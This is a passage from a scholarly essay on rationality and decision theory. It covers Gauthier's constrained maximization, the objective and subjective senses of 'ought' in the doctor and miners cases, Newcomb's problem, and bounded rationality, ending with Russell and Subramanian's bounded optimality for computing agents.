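Gauthier wanted to show that it can be rational to be moral. But economists identify rationality with maximizing one's own utility, and when everyone does that in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome is worse for everyone than some alternative. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always picks the act with the highest utility for himself, given what he expects others to do. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, provided that she does better when they all cooperate than when nobody does, even though she could gain more by cheating them. She treats everyone else as a straightforward maximizer would, so cheats cannot exploit her if she recognizes them.

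Parfit had noticed that it might be best to seem trustworthy without being so, and he set this problem aside by assuming that nobody can deceive anybody. Gauthier assumed only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not infallibly. Whether constrained maximization is advantageous then depends on how accurate these judgments are.

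Suppose that people meet in pairs at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Being cheated is worth 0 to a player, mutual cheating n, mutual cooperation c, and cheating a cooperator d, with 0 < n < c < d. Three more numbers matter:

- r is the proportion of constrained maximizers in the population.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognize each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one takes him for a cooperator, while he sees what she is and cheats her.

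In every other encounter both players cheat and get n. The expected utilities are

EU(constrained) = n + r × p × (c − n) − (1 − r) × q × n

EU(straightforward) = n + r × q × (d − n)

and the constrained maximizer does better exactly when

p/q > (d − n)/(c − n) + (1 − r)/r × n/(c − n).

With payoffs of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the condition simplifies to p/q > 1 + 1/r. If half the population are constrained maximizers, the condition requires them to be more than three times as likely to succeed in cooperating with each other as to be fooled by a cheat. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the ratio is 4, and a constrained maximizer expects 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.3 against a straightforward maximizer's 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. If cheats get better at disguise and q rises to 0.3, the straightforward maximizer does better, expecting 1.3 against 1.25.

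The fewer cooperators there are, the better their judgment has to be. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximizer, the ratio has to exceed 11, because she meets few people she can cooperate with and many who might fool her. Gauthier's argument therefore doesn't show that everyone has reason to be moral regardless of how many others cooperate.

The inequality also compares only two dispositions, but under Gauthier's definition, which Greene quotes, a disposition is rational if and only if the choices it leads to can be expected to yield at least as much utility as those of any alternative disposition. A third disposition might do better than both, such as one that cooperates only when the other player would otherwise detect the cheating.

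### The disputed premise

Up to this point Parfit could agree. If constrained maximization pays, the self-interest theory implies that people should become constrained maximizers. Gauthier went further. As Stephen Darwall explains in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, Gauthier concluded that constrained maximization is the correct theory of rational conduct, and not just the theory that it is rational to get oneself to believe. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, describes the same step: once someone has acquired the disposition, it is rational for her to act on it towards similar people. Applied to the man from the desert, the argument is:

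1. It is rational for him to be disposed to pay.
2. If it is rational to have a disposition to choose in some way, then it is rational to make the choices that express it.
3. So it is rational for him to pay when he gets home.

Parfit accepted the first premise but rejected the second, which was his only disagreement with Gauthier about the case. They agreed that the man does better if he is trustworthy, and that handing over the money makes him poorer and gains him nothing further.

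The cases of the robbery and the island show that the second premise is false if it covers every disposition. Gauthier eventually restricted it, proposing in "Assure and Threaten" (1994) that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than he would have been had he never adopted it. The man from the desert passes this test because paying for a ride is better than spending the night by the road, while the former slave fails it because dying is worse than the life he had. Parfit's counterexample therefore no longer counts against the verdict Gauthier most needed, that the man should pay. But once home, the man can ask why he should compare paying with a night in the desert rather than with keeping his money. It is hard to see how to answer him without assuming that a theory of rationality should assess plans or dispositions rather than single acts.

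Parfit's dilemma is open to a similar charge. Parfit assumes that Gauthier starts from the self-interest theory, including its claim that it is irrational to do what one knows will be worse for oneself, and then uses the theory to support a belief that contradicts it. Gauthier can say that he never accepted that claim. He shared with Parfit's self-interest theorist only the idea that rationality means doing well for oneself, and he applied it to dispositions first and to acts through them, much as Hooker's rule-consequentialism applies the idea of the general good to rules first. On this reading, his theory doesn't recommend its own rejection in the desert, and the criterion for the man's choice agrees with the disposition he has reason to acquire. Gauthier gets this agreement by calling an act rational even though the agent knows he could do something better for himself at that moment.

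## Right by the facts or right by the evidence, 1980 to the present

Once he is home, Parfit's stranded driver knows exactly what he would gain or lose by paying. People often have to choose with less information, and then an act can be right in one sense and wrong in another. An act is objectively right if it is right given all the facts, including those the agent doesn't know, and subjectively right if it is right given what the agent believes or has evidence for. Both are criteria of rightness rather than decision procedures.

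### The drugs and the miners

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor for whom the objectively right act and the subjectively right act differ. Holly Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, gives a version with numbers. Dr. Jill's patient John has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B would partially cure him. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and Jill's evidence makes each equally likely to be the cure. If she does nothing, his complaint will become incurable.

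| | A cures, C kills (50%) | C cures, A kills (50%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Drug B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Jill tries to do what is in fact best. She can't tell whether that is prescribing A or C, but she knows it isn't prescribing B, because one of the other drugs is worth 50. So she knows that B is the wrong drug by this standard, yet nearly everyone agrees that she should prescribe it.

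Choosing the drug most likely to be objectively right would not help Jill. A and C each have a 50% chance and B has none, so she would be risking John's life for a slightly better cure. The sizes of the possible gains and losses matter as well as their probabilities. With these numbers, A has a higher expected value than B only if she is more than about 93% sure that A is the cure.

Donald Regan published a case in 1980 with the same structure as Parfit's later one about miners. In the version in *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’* (Muñoz and Spencer, 2021), 100 miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with even odds, and both shafts are about to flood. If a rescuer blocks the right shaft, everyone survives. If she blocks the wrong one, everyone drowns, and if she blocks neither, ten die. Picking a shaft saves 50 people on average, while blocking neither saves 90 for certain. She should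 block neither, although she knows that blocking one of the shafts would save all 100.

A tempting argument against this conclusion is that if the miners are in A, the rescuer ought to block A, and if they are in B, she ought to block B. They are in one or the other, so she ought to block one or the other. Andrić's *The Case of the Miners* reports that Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane avoid this result by rejecting modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". A less drastic solution is to distinguish two senses of "ought". She objectively ought to block one of the shafts, which is consistent with the claim that she subjectively ought to block neither. Andrić instead defends subjectivism and denies the two conditionals in the sense that produces the paradox.

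### What ought the doctor to do?

Objectivists hold that a person's obligations depend on all the facts about her situation except those about her own beliefs and evidence. On this view, Jill ought to prescribe whichever drug is the cure. Peter Graham, the objectivist whom Smith discusses at length, still agrees that a conscientious doctor would prescribe B. He argues that wrongs vary in seriousness, and that a conscientious doctor would rather commit the small wrong of curing John only partially than risk the grave one of killing him. Graham takes people who say that Jill ought to prescribe B to be talking about what it is rational for her to do given her aims, not about her moral obligation.

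Smith objects that people would say the same about a doctor who had no interest in acting morally. Graham later answered that the relevant aims are those a morally conscientious person would have. Smith thinks this concedes the point, because an "ought" that depends on moral aims the doctor may not share is a moral "ought".

Michael Zimmerman defends prospectivism, the view that an act is right if it has the highest expected value on the agent's evidence. On this view B is the right drug, so Jill doesn't have to do something she knows to be wrong. This is a clear advantage, but prospectivism has trouble with advice. Suppose a pharmacist who knows that A is the cure tells Jill, "You ought to prescribe A." This seems true even before Jill hears it, but on prospectivism it becomes true only when it changes her evidence.

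One can also make rightness depend on what the agent believes, whether or not her beliefs are reasonable. A simple version calls an act subjectively right if it would be objectively right in a world exactly as she believes it to be. Fred Feldman, in *True and Useful* (2012), points out that there may be no such world, because her beliefs have gaps. Jill neither believes that A cures nor believes that it kills, but in any possible world it does one or the other. Richard Chappell discusses a more extreme standard in *Assessing Decision Procedures* (2012), by which the agent ought to do whatever her own beliefs and habits of inference lead her to conclude. Everyone meets this standard whatever they do.

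Parfit held that "ought" has several senses, relative to the facts, to the evidence and to the agent's beliefs. Graham objects that someone facing a decision needs one answer, and that telling Jill she ought to prescribe A in one sense and B in another doesn't help her. Smith replies that Graham's own "ought" of rationality has an objective and a subjective form, so he has the same problem. The problem also seems small in Jill's case, because only the subjective sense gives her an answer she can act on.

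### Principles that people can use

If the objective criterion is of so little use to Jill, one might conclude that it is not a correct moral theory. Bales's distinction between criteria and procedures is one answer to this objection, but it leaves open which procedure belongs with a given criterion. Smith makes a detailed proposal in *Making Morality Work* (2018). In his review of the book, Graham (2019) sets out her definition of what it takes to use a principle. Suppose a principle prescribes acts because they have some feature, such as producing the most good. A person can use the principle directly if she believes that a particular act she could perform has this feature, and if wanting to follow the principle would lead her to conclude that she should perform that act.

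The belief need not be true. A doctor who wrongly thinks that A is the cure can use the principle of doing the most good, although she will kill her patient. Smith thinks that moral theorists have to accept errors like this and can excuse the people who make them. Jill's situation is worse in one respect, because she doesn't believe that any particular drug is best, so she can't use the principle at all.

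Smith's remedy is to keep the objective criterion and add a ranked list of decision guides. The criterion itself comes first, followed by a rule to maximize expected value and then by cruder rules, the last of which permits every option. An agent should follow the highest guide she can use. Jill can't use the criterion, but if she has the numbers in the table, she can maximize expected value, so she will prescribe B.

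Smith adds that the agent must follow the guide because she thinks it suits her criterion. Smith's example is Liz, who accepts act utilitarianism and maximizes expected utility because she can't tell which act will do the most good. Ned does the same calculation, but he may think, as Zimmerman does, that maximizing expected utility makes acts right. Liz and Ned would then perform the same acts by the same procedure but disagree about the criterion.

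People can also be unsure how to rank the guides. Smith adds principles for ranking them, then principles for ranking those, and so on without end, so that an agent finds guidance at whichever level her uncertainty stops. Graham doubts that her uncertainty usually stops, since people tend to become less certain as questions become more abstract.

Graham also thinks Smith's definition of use is too strict. Suppose all that a person knows about a button is that pressing it has a 50% chance of doing some good and a 50% chance of doing nothing. She doesn't believe that pressing it will do more good than leaving it alone, so by Smith's definition she can't use the principle of maximizing utility. Yet she can conclude from that principle that she should press it. Graham is right about the button, but pressing it can't turn out worse than leaving it alone, whereas every option open to Jill might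 turn out worse than another, so the example doesn't show that Jill could use the objective criterion.

Feldman doubts that expected utility is the right supplement. In *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (2006), he criticizes utilitarians whose reason for adopting it is that nobody can foresee which act will do the most good. Like Joyce, he denies that the principle of maximizing expected utility is itself a procedure. Anyone who wants to use it as one has to add the steps, beginning with a list of all the options and all their possible outcomes.

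A real Dr. Jill could not get past the beginning of this procedure. Feldman found a website listing at least 24,000 drugs available for prescription in the United States, and different doses and combinations would give her millions of options. He defines an outcome as a complete way the world might go, so each option has thousands of outcomes or more. He concludes that working out expected utility is even harder than working out actual utility.

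The two tasks are difficult in different ways, though. In the simplified case, Jill can easily calculate expected utilities, but she lacks the information to work out which drug is the cure. Feldman's objection applies to realistic cases, where the agent also lacks the time and memory to do the calculations.

His own two-level theory, in *True and Useful*, combines a true criterion with a practical rule that ordinary people can follow. He sets five conditions for a good match between them. One is that the rule must be helpful, and he thinks telling people to maximize expected utility often fails this condition. His rule relies on an imaginary Utilitarian Moral Guide, who is calm and methodical and understands act utilitarianism but has no factual information that the agent lacks. The agent may consider her options in groups. For example, if somebody asks her to pick a number between one and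 a million and she has no reason to prefer any, she can treat them all as one option.

In *Action Guidance and Rational Decision Procedures* (2012), Chappell calls Smith and Feldman's approach an "instruction manual" approach because they look for rules that almost anyone can follow, however confused. He thinks such rules set too low a standard, since what a person ought to do should not depend on her unreasonable starting beliefs. His objection depends on treating the practical rule as a standard for judging how well people reason. If the rule is only meant to help a confused person act, a confused person has to be able to follow it.

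### Expected utility and the objective "ought"

Decision theorists assess choices by the agent's own probabilities and utilities, so expected utility is a subjective criterion. The corresponding objective criterion is actual value, the value of the outcome an option would in fact produce. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2019), illustrate the difference with three closed boxes. The agent knows only that the middle box holds $9, and that one of the outer boxes holds $10 and the other is empty. She objectively ought to take the box with $10, but it is rational to take the middle one.

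An agent may not even know which of her options has the highest expected utility. Spencer and Wells describe a firefighter who calculates the causal expected value of entering a building by each of three doors, then loses her notes. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the other two scored 10 and 0, but not which scored which, and she has no time to repeat the calculation. Her beliefs about where the residents are have not changed, so the door that scored 10 still has the highest expected value. Spencer and Wells think she should use the middle door. She is in Jill's position, except that the fact she lacks is about her own expectations.

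They use these ideas to argue for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The usual argument relies on causal dominance, the principle that an option is irrational if some other option would be better in every state the agent can't influence. They reject this principle because of cases like the following. An agent presses a white or a black button, using either hand, and receives the contents of the matching box. One box holds $100 and the other nothing. A predictor has tried to put the money in the box that the agent won't choose. The predictor is 90% reliable about right-handed presses but 50% reliable about left-handed ones. Pressing with the right hand earns a $5 bonus.

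Pressing a given button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left, whatever is in the boxes. But people who use their right hand can expect about 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15, while those who use their left can expect about $50, and Spencer and Wells judge that using the left hand is rational.

This sounds like the argument that one-boxers end up rich. Two-boxers reply that the one-boxers had a million dollars in front of them before they chose. But left-handers and right-handers both choose in rooms with exactly $105, and Spencer and Wells conclude that the left-handers do better because of how they choose, not because more money was available to them.

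They also argue that actual value can guide a choice only if the agent can know, of some option, that it has the highest actual value, and would still be in a position to know this on the supposition that she chooses it. They call this stable access. The agent with the buttons lacks it, because as soon as she settles on a right-handed press of one button, she has reason to think that the money is in the other box. The agent in Newcomb's problem has it. If she settles on taking both boxes, she will expect the opaque box to be empty, but she still knows that taking both pays $1,000 more than taking one. Their argument is then:

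1. If an agent has stable access to the fact that one option has the highest actual value, it is irrational for her not to choose it.
2. An agent in Newcomb's problem has stable access to the fact that taking both boxes has the highest actual value.
3. So it is irrational for her not to take both boxes.

Schwarz gives a moral version of Newcomb's problem in *One-boxing and objective consequentialism*. Suppose the boxes contain units of good and the agent wants exactly what a consequentialist thinks she should want. She knows that she morally ought to take both boxes, because that would bring about more good whatever the opaque box contains. Yet evidential decision theory implies that taking both would be irrational. Schwarz concedes that this is not a contradiction, but thinks a decision theory should not have this result.

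### Can one-boxers resist the argument?

One-boxers can deny that the objective "ought" depends on actual value. Arif Ahmed, a one-boxer, suggested to Spencer and Wells that it depends on what they call e-actual value. This is the value the agent would expect from an option if she knew every relevant fact for which her choice provides no evidence. Her choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box, so she is not assumed to know that. She is assumed to know whether the predictor was right, since the chance of that is 99% whatever she does. If the predictor was right, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so she objectively ought to take one box.

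Spencer and Wells reply with a case they call the Frustrater. An envelope holds $40, and a reliable predictor has distributed $100 between boxes A and B to frustrate the agent. If the predictor expected the agent to take one box, she put the whole $100 in the other, and if she expected the agent to take the envelope, she put $50 in each box. Suppose the $100 is in fact in box A. By e-actual value, the agent objectively ought to take the envelope, though taking box A would give her $60 more. This is strange, because the objective ought is supposed to take account of all the facts. A one-boxer who accepts the result has to give up the ordinary idea of the objectively best option, though the case doesn't show that one-boxing is irrational.

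A one-boxer can also deny that options have objective values. Ahmed and Spencer (2019), in *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, argue that evidential decision theory is incompatible with objective values, because the theory sometimes forbids an option that the agent is certain has the highest objective value. One of them is inclined to respond by rejecting objective values, and the other by rejecting evidential decision theory.

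Another way to resist is to deny that it is always rational for an agent to do what she knows she objectively ought to do. Jill's case shows that an agent may knowingly do what is objectively wrong. Muñoz and Spencer argue that she may also rightly decline to do what she knows she objectively ought to do. Whether the rescuer objectively ought to block shaft A or shaft B, she ought to block a shaft, just as someone who ought to go to Paris ought to go to France. So she knows that she objectively ought to block a shaft, even though she should not block one. Chappell, in *monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020), rejects this kind of inference in general, since blocking a shaft might mean blocking the wrong one and killing everybody.

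The argument for two-boxing survives on either view, because someone who blocks a shaft may block the right one or the wrong one, but taking both boxes involves no such further choice. Muñoz and Spencer accept a link restricted to fully specific options and observe that it still conflicts with evidential decision theory.

Gallow's *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best* (2024) raises a problem that affects two-boxers as well. Casey has to choose between envelopes c and d, and he knows that a predictor has correctly forecast his choice. If she forecast c, she put $1 in c and nothing in d. If she forecast d, she put, say, $1,000 in d and nothing in c. Casey is 99.9% sure, correctly, that he will take c. The causal expected value of c is then 0.999 × $1 = $0.999, and that of d is 0.001 × $1,000 = $1, so causal decision theory implies that he should take d. But if well-founded confidence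 of 99.9% is enough for knowledge, Casey knows that c has more money in it.

Spencer has held that nobody can know that one option is better than another with a higher expected value. In Gallow's counterexample, Grant is six feet tall and Emilia is almost certainly five feet tall, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a growth ray has made her 2,000 feet tall. Her expected height is about seven feet, yet if the ray has not hit her, one can know that Grant is taller. Similarly, it can be rational to buy insurance even if one knows that one won't need it.

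Casey's knowledge is also stable, since settling on c would make him more confident that c holds the money. His case therefore counts against the first premise of Spencer and Wells's argument if stable access requires only knowledge. Two-boxers can repair the premise by requiring certainty, as Ahmed and Spencer do in their version. The agent in Newcomb's problem can be certain that the two boxes together contain more than the opaque box alone. Gallow accepts that if Casey were certain he would take c, causal decision theory would no longer imply that he should take d.

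Spencer and Wells wanted to defend both two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and taking the envelope in the Frustrater. In *Newcomb, Frustrated* (2024), Borchert and Spencer combine the two problems into one and argue that the two verdicts are hard to hold together. A two-boxer who gives up the second verdict can return to the simpler argument from causal dominance, but has to accept that it is rational to take a box that a reliable predictor has probably left empty.

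## Judging programs instead of acts when computation is limited, 1952 to 1995

The doctor with three drugs can't tell which one is the cure because she lacks information. A person can also have all the information needed to answer a question and still not know the answer, because she hasn't worked it out. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage described someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The definition of π fixes every digit, and expected utility theory assumes that people know whatever follows logically from what they know. So the theory implies that she should bet on the correct digit. In practice she would have to compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

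Suppose the prize is $10. If she treats all ten digits as equally likely, a guess is worth $1. Computing the digit would make the bet worth $10, so the computation is worthwhile only if it costs her less than $9. Savage asked whether the theory could include this kind of reasoning or whether trying to include it would lead to paradox.

### Good and Simon

The statistician I. J. Good had already proposed, in "Rational Decisions" (1952), that people should weigh the time and effort of thinking when they make a decision. In 1971 he called this "type II" rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", to distinguish it from "type I" rationality, which is ordinary expected utility maximization (quoted in Russell and Subramanian, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, 1995). A type II chess player with a time limit would examine whichever positions lead her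 to the best move she can find in that time.

Herbert Simon thought that limited computation called for asking how an agent decides. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), he called behaviour substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Choosing the cheapest diet that meets given nutritional requirements is substantively rational for someone who wants to save money, however she finds it. It is procedurally rational only if she found it by appropriate deliberation.

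Simon's example of a problem that needs the second notion is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a number of cities. Comparing every route would solve it, but twenty cities have about 60 million billion routes, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need almost two years. Mathematicians have since found methods that solve far larger cases exactly without checking every route, so what is feasible depends on the known algorithms as well as on the machines. Simon's conclusion still holds for any problem that remains infeasible with both. It is pointless to prescribe the best solution to someone who can't find it with acceptable effort, and a useful theory will recommend efficient ways of finding good solutions.

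He had seen the same need in business. After the Second World War, American corporations invited academic economists into their offices. The economists found that managers had a criterion, which was to set marginal cost equal to marginal revenue, but lacked a procedure for estimating what another dollar of research or advertising would bring in.

Simon and his colleagues devised a procedure for setting a factory's production level. They approximated the true costs with a quadratic function, which made the best plan easy to compute using only the average of each forecast. They expected the best decision in the model to be a good decision in the factory. Other analysts kept more realistic detail and gave up looking for the best plan. Simon regarded both methods as satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough.

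Simon admitted that one could describe such methods as optimizing by adding a cost of computation and finding the best point to stop, which is essentially Good's proposal. But he thought the important change would remain, because the analyst would still be looking for a practicable procedure and no longer for the best solution.

Simon's two notions don't correspond exactly to criterion and procedure, because procedural rationality is itself a standard for judging behaviour by the process that produced it.

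### The value of a computation

Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed Good's idea into a rule for programs that must decide whether to keep computing. They treated each computation as an act with its own expected utility. The value of a computation is the expected gain from any change it makes to the program's choice, minus the utility lost through the time it takes.

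Take a chess program that estimates move A at 10 and move B at 8, and so prefers A. Another second spent on B would raise its estimate of B to 14 with a probability of 25%, or lower it to 6 with a probability of 75%. These average 8, so the program can't expect the search to make B look better. But it can switch to B if the estimate rises and stay with A if it falls, which gives

0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 10 = 11

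against the 10 it expects without searching. The gain is 1. If a second costs 0.4, the computation has a value of 0.6, and the program should do it. Suppose that a second spent on A would move the estimate of A to either 9 or 11. The program would play A in both cases, so that computation has a value of −0.4, although it would make the program's opinion of A more accurate.

Computations can be worth doing together even when none is worth doing alone. Suppose the search on B would instead move its estimate to 6.5 or 9.5 with equal probability. Neither this search nor the one on A can change the choice by itself. But if the program does both, there is a one in four chance that A falls to 9 and B rises to 9.5, in which case switching to B gains half a point. A program that evaluates only single computations will miss this gain, but one that evaluates every possible sequence will have no time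 left to play. Russell and Subramanian say that techniques of this kind offer useful insights, but that there is no reason to think the approximations are optimal in any sense.

### The regress

Calculating the value of a computation is also a computation and takes time, which raises the question of whether the program should first decide if that calculation is worth doing. Conlisk describes this difficulty in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, a 1996 survey of the economic literature. Let P be the problem of finding the decision with the highest payoff, and let F(P) be the problem of choosing how much effort to spend on P to maximize the expected payoff minus the cost of that effort. F(P) will often be harder than P, so someone who can't solve P has no obvious way of solving F(P). Allowing for the cost of solving F(P) creates a third problem, F(F(P)), and so on without end. Savage had already suspected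 in 1954 that treating calculation as an act would lead to a "fruitless and endless regression".

Lipman (1991) gave the most ambitious reply in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*. He imagined an agent who can take either $100 or a payment that is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent knows this rule but not whether the number is prime, so he is uncertain about the payment. He can also test the number. If he doesn't know which test to use, he can buy a book of algorithms, but he may not know which book to buy. Each way of removing an uncertainty is another option he may be uncertain about.

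Lipman proved that this sequence of ever larger sets of options has an end. Past every finite stage, it reaches a set that already contains every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about the options in it. The agent then takes the option he perceives to be best. Lipman meant the sequence as the economist's way of building a complete description of the agent's situation, not as something the agent thinks through.

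This shows that a complete description is possible, but it does little to help someone decide how long to think. Lipman assumes that people choose what they perceive to be best, and he grants that their perceptions may be badly wrong. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, adds that the higher problems take more and more effort to solve and soon bring smaller benefits, so the problem at the end of the sequence hardly resembles one that a limited agent faces. Conlisk advises economists to stop at F(P) in practice, and he suspects that an account of behaviour must ultimately rely on something other than optimization, such as learning or adaptation. People do stop somewhere, and Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, takes the problem to be explaining what makes stopping rational.

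Bales's distinction suggests a partial answer. The regress is a problem for an agent who has to apply the standard before she acts. If type II rationality is a criterion, she doesn't have to. If she stops thinking out of habit at the point that serves her best, she has met the standard without solving F(P) or anything above it. But then type II rationality is no easier to use than plain expected utility maximization. Mongin, in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, treats the regress as relevant to whether optimizing is enough to make a choice rational.

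### Bounded optimality

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging a machine's program instead of its individual decisions, because the designer controls only the program, which generates the machine's computations and acts. They distinguished four standards for judging an agent.

| Standard | What it requires | A chess program that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | At every instant, the act with the highest expected utility given what the agent has perceived | Plays the best move without delay |
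| Calculative rationality | Eventually, the act that was best when the agent began to think | Plays the best move, however late |
| Metalevel rationality | For each decision, the best combination of computations and act | Examines exactly the right positions, and spends no time on choosing them |
| Bounded optimality | The best program that the machine can run | Scores at least as well on average as any other program for the same computer |

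No real machine can achieve perfect rationality in a complicated environment, because choosing takes time. Calculative rationality is attainable but may be useless, since a calculatively rational chess program might take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. Metalevel rationality, which is how Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's type II rationality, has the same problem as perfect rationality, because choosing computations also takes time.

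Their definition of bounded optimality starts with a machine M and the set L of all the programs it can run. A designer has a probability distribution p over the environments E in which the machine might have to operate. She also has a utility function U over everything that might happen there. The program itself need not represent either of them. The value of a program l is the utility of what happens when M runs it, averaged over the environments:

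V(l) = Σ p(E) × U(l, M, E)

and a bounded-optimal program is any program with the highest value:

l_opt = argmax V(l), where l ranges over L.

Perfect rationality maximizes the same quantity over all conceivable ways of responding to the environment, including those that no program could carry out on M in time. Bounded optimality restricts the choice to programs that M can run. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of about 67 million different programs. Because this number is finite, at least one of the programs has the highest expected score in tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian write that they are not yet ready to identify it.

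### An exact method and a heuristic

Suppose that a machine can run one of two programs, and that it gets nothing if it hasn't chosen by a deadline that varies from case to case. An exact method always finds the best option, worth 100, but finishes in time in only 40% of cases. A heuristic, meaning a quick rule that usually gives a decent answer, finds an option worth 60 and finishes in 95% of cases. Then

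V(exact) = 0.40 × 100 = 40

V(heuristic) = 0.95 × 60 = 57

and the heuristic is the better program. Assume that the heuristic finishes whenever the exact method would have. In 40% of cases the machine then takes an option worth 60 when the exact method would have found one worth 100 in time. The better program makes the worse choice in all of these cases, and it makes up for them in the 55% of cases where only the heuristic finishes.

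Which method is better depends on the computer's speed. If the computer were fast enough for the exact method to finish in more than 57% of cases, the exact method would beat the heuristic's score of 57. If the exact method finished in more than 60% of cases, it would beat the heuristic no matter how much the heuristic was sped up.

The machine may also be able to run both. If it runs the heuristic first and keeps that answer in reserve, the exact method starts later and finishes in, say, 35% of cases. The combined program is worth

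0.35 × 100 + 0.60 × 60 = 71

which beats either method alone. It still makes the worse choice sometimes, because in 5% of cases the exact method would have finished if it had started at once.

Russell and Subramanian proved results of this kind for a simple agent that faces a series of separate decisions and has a stock of procedures, each with a known running time and average quality. Its program is a list of procedures to run in order, and when time runs out the agent acts on the best answer so far. If it knows the deadline, the best program is the single procedure of highest quality that finishes in time. If each second of running time lowers the value of the answer by a fixed amount, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after that reduction. If the deadline is uncertain, the best program can be a sequence that runs from quick, crude procedures to slow, accurate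 ones. They gave an algorithm that finds the best such sequence without comparing them all.

They tested it on a simulated machine that sorts mail by reading zip codes. Letters arrive at irregular intervals, and the machine must decide where to send each one before the next arrives. The procedures were 40 neural networks (programs that learn to recognise patterns from examples), which took from 1 to 40 seconds to run, with the slower ones being more accurate. At the most productive rate, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrivals became more irregular, because the quick networks at the start of the sequence gave the machine an answer to use when a letter came early.

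The designer doesn't need to know the procedures' qualities in advance. Russell and Subramanian showed that if the machine learns its procedures from experience, and each is within ε of the best one for its running time, the program built from them will very likely fall short of the best possible by at most ε plus twice the error in the quality estimates.

These are proofs of bounded optimality, but for agents that only work through a list. Russell and Subramanian expected the strict standard to be hard to meet when the designer can choose from a larger space of programs.

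### Asymptotic bounded optimality

They therefore defined a weaker standard, borrowing from the theory of algorithms. When comparing sorting methods, computer scientists usually ignore a twofold difference in speed and look at how quickly the running time grows as the lists get longer. Similarly, a program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, for some constant k, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine. In the worst-case version, this must hold for every environment above some level of complexity.

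The weaker standard allows a designer to build a single program that handles every possible deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on. If the deadline is just over 4 seconds, the best program for 8 seconds is at least as good as the best for that deadline, and the machine completes it after 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds. A machine four times as fast completes it in 3.75 seconds, before the deadline. The same arithmetic works for any deadline, so a fourfold increase in speed makes up for not knowing the deadline.

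A designer with a particular machine may find asymptotic bounded optimality too generous. If some faster computer would let the exact method above finish in 71% of cases, the method satisfies the average-case version of the standard when its only competitors are the heuristic and the combined program, even though it is the worst of the three on the computer she owns. Knowing that a program would be good enough on better hardware helps her compare designs, but it doesn't settle which one to install today.

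### Whose regress?

A machine that runs a bounded-optimal program doesn't face a regress of deciding how to decide. Any choices it makes about how long to think are steps in the program, and the designer has already counted the time they take.

The problem does arise for the designer, who has to find the best program with limited time and a limited brain. She can do this for the mail sorter, because the algorithm is quick. For chess she can't, and she has to decide how long to improve her program before using it. She has one advantage over the machine, since she designs the program once and the machine uses it many times. Sailors benefit from the Nautical Almanack for the same reason. If replacing the exact method with the heuristic gains 17 units per decision, and the design work loses 10,000 units, the total gain exceeds the loss after 589 decisions. But she has to decide when to stop designing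 without a program, unless she has one for that too.

A version of Savage's bet also poses a problem for bounded optimality. If a machine's only task is to name one particular remote digit of π, the best program prints the correct digit at once and computes nothing, because the digit is the same in every environment. That program is very short, but a designer who doesn't know the digit can't tell it from the nine programs that print other digits. Expected utility theory required too much of the bettor because it assumed she knew the logical consequences of what she knew. Bounded optimality doesn't assume this about the machine, but the designer may still not know which program has the highest value, even though the answer follows logically from facts about the machine and its environments.

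Bounded optimality is therefore a criterion for evaluating decision procedures, and in Kagan's terms its evaluative focal point is the program. It does not give the machine or its designer a procedure to follow. The machine may run the best program without representing any standard, and the designer still needs a method of searching among programs.

This leaves open how to judge the acts. Russell and Subramanian compare their move to the shift in ethics from judging individual acts to judging general policies, though they note that philosophers had other reasons for it. Suppose the heuristic takes the option worth 60 when the exact method would have found the one worth 100 in time. A global consequentialist would say that the machine chose wrongly by following the right program. One could instead say that its choice was right because it came from the right program, as Hooker would say of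 the employee who told the truth.

Thorstad finds the second view in Simon's definition of procedural rationality and rejects it. His example is a conference-goer who books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, lies within five miles, has three stars and offers breakfast. This is a sensible way to choose a hotel, but it could lead her to reject an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and to book a barely satisfactory one near the top of her price range. If someone points this out, she will probably wish she had booked the other room, and she won't reply that her choice was rational because her method was. Thorstad concludes that we should apply the standard of maximizing value separately to the act and to the deliberation, so she deliberated rationally but booked irrationally.

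Her reaction seems to count against the idea that a good method makes every choice it produces correct. A defender of Simon can answer that she regrets the outcome and would be right to use the same method next time. Thorstad agrees that she would be right to use it again, but they disagree about whether to call last week's booking a mistake. A designer who wants to improve the method has a reason to call it one. To find out whether five miles was a sensible limit, the designer has to compare the method's choices with better ones.

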